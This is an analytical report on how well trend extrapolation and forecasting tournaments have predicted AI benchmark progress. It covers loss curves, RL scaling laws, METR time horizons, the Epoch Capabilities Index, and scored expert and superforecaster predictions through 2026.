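Suppose a forecaster knew the losses and scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which was a reasoning model. On a straight line through those two models, the score rises 10 points when loss falls by 0.027. o3 has the same loss as GPT-4o, so the line gives it a score of 127, which is 22 points too low. The forecaster would also have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to beat o3.

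Anthropic's models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. This training also teaches the model to reason at length, which gives it more computation for each answer, and the figures alone don't show how much of the gains comes from that extra computation. Either way, the gains don't show up in the pretraining loss.

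OpenAI's loss data may be unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that the held-out text was small, that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The tokenizer change can't explain the results in the table, though, because all four models came after it.

### What Pachocki and Kaplan expect from loss

Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better text prediction, and that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but treats it as only a lower bound on the finished model's capabilities.

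A lower bound helps a forecaster only where earlier models have reached the same loss. Someone who knew GPT-4o's score could have guessed that GPT-4.5, with its lower loss, would score at least 127. No earlier model has reached a loss of 0.70, so the forecaster knows only that a new model at that loss should be at least about as good as its predecessors, assuming competent post-training.

OpenAI's history from 2023 to 2025 fits Kaplan's view better than Pachocki's. Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning models. If reinforcement learning only brings out capabilities the model learned in pretraining, gains at a fixed loss should eventually run out, but they hadn't after almost three years. Pachocki's view has more support from 2026, when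 loss began to fall quickly.

That fall is a reason for caution about extending a loss curve by date. Cotra and Denain placed the bend in February 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the flat stretch reflected one company's difficulties, and nobody could have predicted the date of the recovery from the curve.

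### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to make post-training as predictable as pretraining. They usually track the pass rate on held-out problems, which can't exceed 100%, so a power law that improves without limit is the wrong curve to fit.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

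R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose two training recipes both start from 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The second has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point after 4,000. At 5,000 GPU-hours the second recipe leads by 37% to 33%. At 14,000 they are level, and at 100,000 the first leads by 56% to 49%. A developer who compared them only in runs shorter than 14,000 GPU-hours would choose the recipe that scores lower in longer runs.

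The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Recipes differed in their ceilings, but many details that practitioners argue about, such as how to normalise the rewards, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the extended curve.

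This is an advance for developers deciding whether to continue a run. It is less useful before training, because the fit needs a pretrained model and half of the reinforcement learning run. The extrapolation covers a factor of two in compute, and the held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems. Anthropic, by contrast, trains its models in thousands of environments, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

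In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the error followed a power law in compute and data. Larger models learned more from the same compute, although this advantage began to level off. Researchers could in principle use such a law to forecast a large model's error from the results of smaller ones, at least in mathematics.

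Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that the score rises by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. It plotted these gains on a competition mathematics test and a set of hard programming problems. Steady gains make the result of the next doubling easy to predict. They are little help in predicting where scores will level off, because the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks straight when steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

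The gains can also take enormous increases in compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show scores on the mathematics test AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. When reinforcement learning uses a thousandth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds less than 1% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A forecaster who extends an early trend in reasoning models assumes that developers will pay for these increases or find a cheaper way to get the same gains.

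The hinted scaling laws of van Adrichem and colleagues don't solve this problem because their formula has no term for the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

### The best scores at a given amount of compute

Because post-training varies, another approach is to predict the best result it is likely to achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling* collected thousands of benchmark results from existing models and estimated an upper boundary for scores at each level of pretraining compute.

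Their method, quantile regression, penalises misses above and below the curve differently. To estimate the 95th percentile, for example, each point by which a model beats the curve counts 19 times as much as each point by which it falls short. The curve with the lowest total penalty has about 5% of the models above it. An ordinary fit runs through the middle of the models' scores, so it mixes the results of careful and careless post-training.

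The researchers fitted the boundary to earlier generations of models and checked it on later ones. The boundary was mostly stable, so a developer with a given amount of compute could have predicted roughly how high the best models would score. Mathematical reasoning was the exception because its boundary kept rising.

That exception is a problem for the method because developers have used reinforcement learning most heavily in mathematics. The method works only where post-training isn't improving quickly. It also predicts the upper boundary of what a developer could achieve, and most models fall below it.

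### METR's time horizon

A forecaster can also ignore compute and loss and extrapolate the performance of the best models by release date. This trend reflects every source of improvement, including post-training, but extrapolating it works only if they all continue together.

METR's time horizon, which Ord used in his half-life formula, is the best-known measure for this purpose. METR fits a curve to each model's results on tasks that it has timed people doing:

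P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon, because the predicted chance of success on a task of that length is σ(0), or one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β is about 0.7. On the same curve, its chance of completing a four-hour task is roughly 20%.

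The last step is to plot the logarithm of the best horizon against release date and fit a straight line. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days, which means horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year. The recent trend is steeper. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

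Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Thirteen months of growth would bring that to 20 hours by the end of 2026 at the slower rate, or 48 hours at the faster rate.

In January 2026, Cotra made this forecast by starting from the long-run trend and allowing for some acceleration (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

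The doubt about measurement was justified, since METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. When a model fails so few tasks, the fitted horizon depends heavily on each failure. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated.

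### How far the trend depends on the tasks

The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to account for failed human attempts and for tasks whose times METR had to estimate. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

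If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler mentions and the public data can't rule out.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming a straight line as METR did. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

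A model that improves steadily would cross the flat stretch quickly, so its horizon would seem to grow faster and then slow down. Some of the fast growth in horizons below half an hour may therefore come from the choice of tasks. That choice can't explain the jump from 5 to 12 hours, because the curve is nearly straight at those lengths.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmark scores instead of human working times. Its basic formula gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a:

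expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27% and one with 150 should score 73%. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together puts them on one scale. Researchers can then compare two models that share no benchmarks, provided that scores from other models link the benchmarks each was tested on. They can also deal with saturation by adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

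Epoch fixes the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 150 isn't "15% better" than 130.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month. Adding 6 points a year to that score gives 144 for November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, so a forecaster who extended the older rate would have been 10 points too low. Adding 14 points a year gives 153, but this isn't a successful forecast, because the rate comes from the same period.

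Researchers disagree about when the change happened. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date is five months before the first reasoning model. These estimated dates are imprecise, so reasoning models could still be the cause, but the April date is a reason not to treat them as the whole explanation.

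Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve would have best forecast AI progress. Epoch took the data up to a given date and fitted eight curves to it, including a straight line, an exponential and one that reaches infinity at a finite time. It measured each curve's error over the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. It ran the test on its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems.

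For the first three, the best forecasts came from fitting two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

This was a backtest, and the two-line curve benefits from hindsight because Epoch chose it in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no data from reasoning models to justify fitting a second line.

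WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. Epoch warns that there were few early data points, but the result fits the idea that progress has sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model.

### A forecast of agents' scores for early 2026

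In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a forecast before the outcome was known. They first compared six methods by backtesting them on 38 models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability.

The chosen method predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings come from chess, and here they summarise people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes.

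Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two versions of its forecasts. The "low elicitation" version assumes an agent that nobody has optimised and that uses no extra computation when answering. The "high elicitation" version allows for better prompts, tools and supporting software. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source programs, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation by the beginning of 2026.

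Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about 6 points too high. The same model solved about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent. That is 20 points above the lower forecast, although the comparison is imperfect because the model could reason before acting.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method left out recent gains from computation at answer time and might be too cautious. It was too cautious for the simple agent. They also expected elicitation to add 33 points, but the actual gain was about 7. Developers had evidently trained into the models much of what outside software used to supply, a change that a trend in chatbot ratings could not show.

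### Claude Mythos Preview and the faster pace at Anthropic

The latest dispute over trends concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Its index score was well above the previous trend. Forecasters have to decide whether this was a single jump, after which progress returns to the old rate, or part of a lasting acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how fast AI capabilities were advancing. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speedup to AI systems doing AI research. Mowshowitz adds that a single jump could explain the capabilities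 of the public models alone, but not those of the unreleased ones.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the data and found that a mixture also fits well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's own line rises by 29 points a year, against about 15 before. After one year, the single-jump and lasting-acceleration forecasts would differ by about 14 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. A handful of models can't yet distinguish reliably between METR's line and dprkay's.

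Extrapolating in a straight line is also harder to justify if AI systems are now speeding up the research that produces their successors, because the rate of progress would then depend on the level already reached. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders can't examine its reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

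The material that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results. These are the kind of forecasts that outsiders would most like to score, but Anthropic has not published them.

### Measuring the newest models

In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the newest models' capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

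Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some tasks remained exponential but that models were still weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who applied the trend in software tasks to research judgement would have been too optimistic.

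In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Naam converted index scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios are large, but they compare different things. The converted horizons are estimates, not METR's measurements, and everyday work is less tidy than a test task. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any ten-hour job, but it is weaker evidence against the trend on METR's own tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This matters more for forecasting, because a constant correction would not account for it.

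### From the trend to one training run

A date trend describes the best models available at a given time, and a particular training run may not produce one of them. Epoch's usual method keeps only models that beat every earlier release, so disappointing models never affect the trend line. METR may skip some releases because it has limited capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

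A forecast based on GPT-4.5's release date or its low loss would have been too high. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, when the trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini gives about 143. It scored 137 in Anthropic's version of the index, below o1's score from two months earlier. The most useful fact for a forecaster was that OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the reasoning training it gave o1, which can't be inferred from the date or the loss.

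An accurate forecast of a model's overall index score doesn't tell us which subjects the model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra's 170 in mathematics made up the difference. A regulator worried about hacking would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking.

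Release dates also depend on decisions unrelated to what a training run can produce. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI systems improving themselves. If the developer then trains the same model in the same way, its score predicted from the trend will be higher only because it is released later.

A forecaster also can't use the release date to compare plans for the same training run. A developer might want to know what would happen if they halved the reinforcement learning or removed the biology texts from the training data, but each plan would have the same release date and therefore the same forecast.

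## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Forecasters can take into account things they may know about that a trend line leaves out, such as which tests developers are working on or how soon they plan to release a model. Since 2018, several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters to predict AI test scores, and have later checked the predictions. Some participants are "superforecasters", people who ranked near the top of earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

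In most of these contests, forecasters predict the best score that any public model will reach by a certain date. That score depends partly on what developers decide to train, release and report, so even a perfect record would not prove that people can predict the result of a particular training run. Trends by release date have the same limitation.

The table lists the main forecasts in the order in which people made them. For groups, it gives the median or a similar average.

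| When and who | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, paid forecasters | MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| August 2021, paid forecasters | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| 2022, experts | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | won in July 2025 |
| 2022, superforecasters | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | won in July 2025 |
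| December 2024, AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Around the end of 2024, online survey | RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Same survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same survey | Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same survey | OSWorld (operating a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
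| Same survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* scenario | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Summer 2025, expert panel | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Summer 2025, expert panel | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Late 2025, expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
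| Spring 2026, expert panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

### The first contests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran an AI contest with the AI Index from December 2018 to December 2019. Members made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), their average Brier score on the questions with known answers was 0.146. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses. But many questions were still open, and the ones that resolve early may be easier than the rest.

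In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned another 111 questions about outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the forecasts for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast gave probabilities across a range of values, and Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100.

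Across all the questions, the forecasters' overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. When Prieto separated the questions by subject, progress on benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly. Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI, since one question concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

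The forecasts only narrowly beat chance. They averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's logarithmic scale, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero on this scale. Prize money evidently didn't fix the problem, and having more forecasters on a question didn't either. The longest-range forecasts were no worse than the others.

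### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH test, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of every June from 2022 to 2025.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the first results for MATH and MMLU were both in the far tails of the forecasts. Forecasters also somewhat underestimated progress on a video test, but they overestimated progress on a test of images altered to fool the model.

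The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, which Google released on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was around 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, so the size of the error was partly due to the timing of the deadline. But the forecasters had given a score of 50% almost no chance, and they had predicted only a little over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was aggressive. Barnett's Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), closed in January 2025 with an answer of 94.8%.

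Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, gave a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but he thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that used software without this limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

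The history of other tests offered the forecasters a reason to give wider ranges. One commenter on Steinhardt's review pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. When few people have tried a new test, a low score is weak evidence that the test will stay hard.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned them that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because he estimated that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give a score of 74.2%.

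He also assessed the reasons behind his forecast, which few forecasters do. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text and that a new model might have less specialised training than an old one. OpenAI fine-tuned its record-setting model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. The first oversight would make a forecast too low and the second would make it too high, so his accuracy may be partly due to errors that cancelled out.

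One Hypermind participant did not forecast on the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so forecasts made after that were about a model that had already been trained.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, then tried to change each other's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

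On three benchmarks, AI did better than most participants thought likely. Experts gave the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages) probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters gave them 9%, 7% and 20%. With Mathematical Olympiad gold included, the average probability across the four outcomes was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. One surprise of this size would prove little, but four are stronger evidence that participants underestimated AI progress, even though the same advances in language models lie behind all of them.

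The experts may have been better informed rather than better at forecasting. In the first round, superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached around the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that experts may have heard about Minerva before answering. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round.

Superforecasters' low forecasts for AI did not come from a general distrust of new technology, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were further off, at 0.60 million.

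Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the MATH benchmark, predicting no change from 2022 would have been very inaccurate.

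### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the group's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This group could be expected to overestimate AI more than most.

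Forecasters did well on benchmarks, according to a review published by Epoch AI. On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast had a mean absolute error of 10 points. A forecaster who expected no change would have missed by about 30 points, even with the starting scores raised to include OpenAI's new o3 model.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. The announcement of o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was running. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. The median for both groups combined was 40%. The forecasters who knew about o3 were also relying on OpenAI's own test of the model, but the outcome depended on Epoch's test, where o3's highest score was only 18.7%.

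Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified by 7 points, though their reasoning was good. They argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that developers were training for this test, and that scores rise quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch agrees with these arguments and is puzzled by the result. Faulty questions probably explain only part of the overestimate, since the many models Epoch ran had together solved 87% of the problems.

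The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Many others expected companies not to report a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic reported one. Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had recreated 39 of the 40 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them.

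The other two results, from RE-Bench and OSWorld, need some care. RE-Bench assigns 0 to the starting code and 1 to an expert's solution. The final score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the strongest competing models. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the beginning and end of the year come from different versions of the test. Forecasters who were pessimistic about OSWorld scores had assumed the test required good vision, but models can do much of it through text commands.

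Cotra finished third of the 421 forecasters, but Cotra's forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. The FrontierMath forecast was too low because Cotra submitted it about a week before the o3 announcement.

### OpenAI's risk levels and help with biology

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

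Under OpenAI's rule, a model would reach "high" on the weapons rating if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give people with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that a new kind of threat was unlikely within a year, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would give non-experts much help, but Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 met the second condition. It adds that a 2025 study found superforecasters and biology experts "drastically underestimating" the help models give.

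This is the most worrying error in the survey, because safety frameworks depend on this kind of forecast. It is also hard to score, because the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and respondents had to predict both the model's ability and how OpenAI would judge it. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

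*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI takes over AI research, and includes numerical predictions that readers can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 the figure was about 75%, according to a preliminary update. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

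The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives between 58 and 66%, while averaging over single predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer grouping by category, which gives the lower figures.

The scenario's least accurate prediction was that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5%. The time-horizon forecast is harder to grade because an error in the published graph made it disagree with the model behind it, which in effect left two forecasts. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from the model.

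A scenario can still be useful if it predicts faster progress than occurs. This scenario described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted, and counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

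### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts regularly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

When the panel first forecast FrontierMath, the best score was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, with a one in four chance of more than 41.3%. The actual score was 40.7%, just below that threshold. The forecasts for later years did much worse. Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026, already above the median forecasts of 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030, and above the median expert's 75th percentile of 93% for 2030.

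Todd, who was also on the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The 2026 forecast was out of date within months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast about 80% for the end of the year, which was closer.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately afterwards, matching the forecast for 2030. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

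These jumps look larger than they are. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so a score of 53% would mean eight solved. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem each, and two of them had solved the same one. The panel was still wrong, but a forecast of 14% means about two problems, and a few lucky solutions can double that.

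In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. METR's highest figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had therefore occurred in under three weeks. Todd's forecast of 6 hours still looked on track in October.

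LEAP's experts also disagree widely, which the medians do not show. Murphy and colleagues calculate that differences between experts account for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. On any given question, some panellists were much closer to the outcome than the median was. The panel will be more useful once it can show whether the same people are right repeatedly.

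### Famous problems in mathematics

The worst forecasts concern mathematical research. In the December 2024 ESPAI survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd reports a median of about 2054. AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved only one of them in the next 25 years. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

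Researchers had also been too cautious about less famous theorems. Respondents to an earlier survey, cited in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2037. In January 2026, Cotra was roughly 80% confident that no AI would be able to write such a paper from scratch by the end of the year.

LEAP's experts put the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In the written reasons given in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), pessimists cited the slow rate of solutions since 2000 and doubted that language models could supply "deep conceptual breakthroughs". They thought that Olympiad problems, which students solve in an afternoon with known methods, were poor evidence about problems that can take a whole career. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027 for a similar reason,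 because he had expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

Some pessimists gave low numbers partly because of the institute's procedure. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, so these forecasters considered 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. It would have been clearer to ask when AI would produce a proof and to specify who should judge it.

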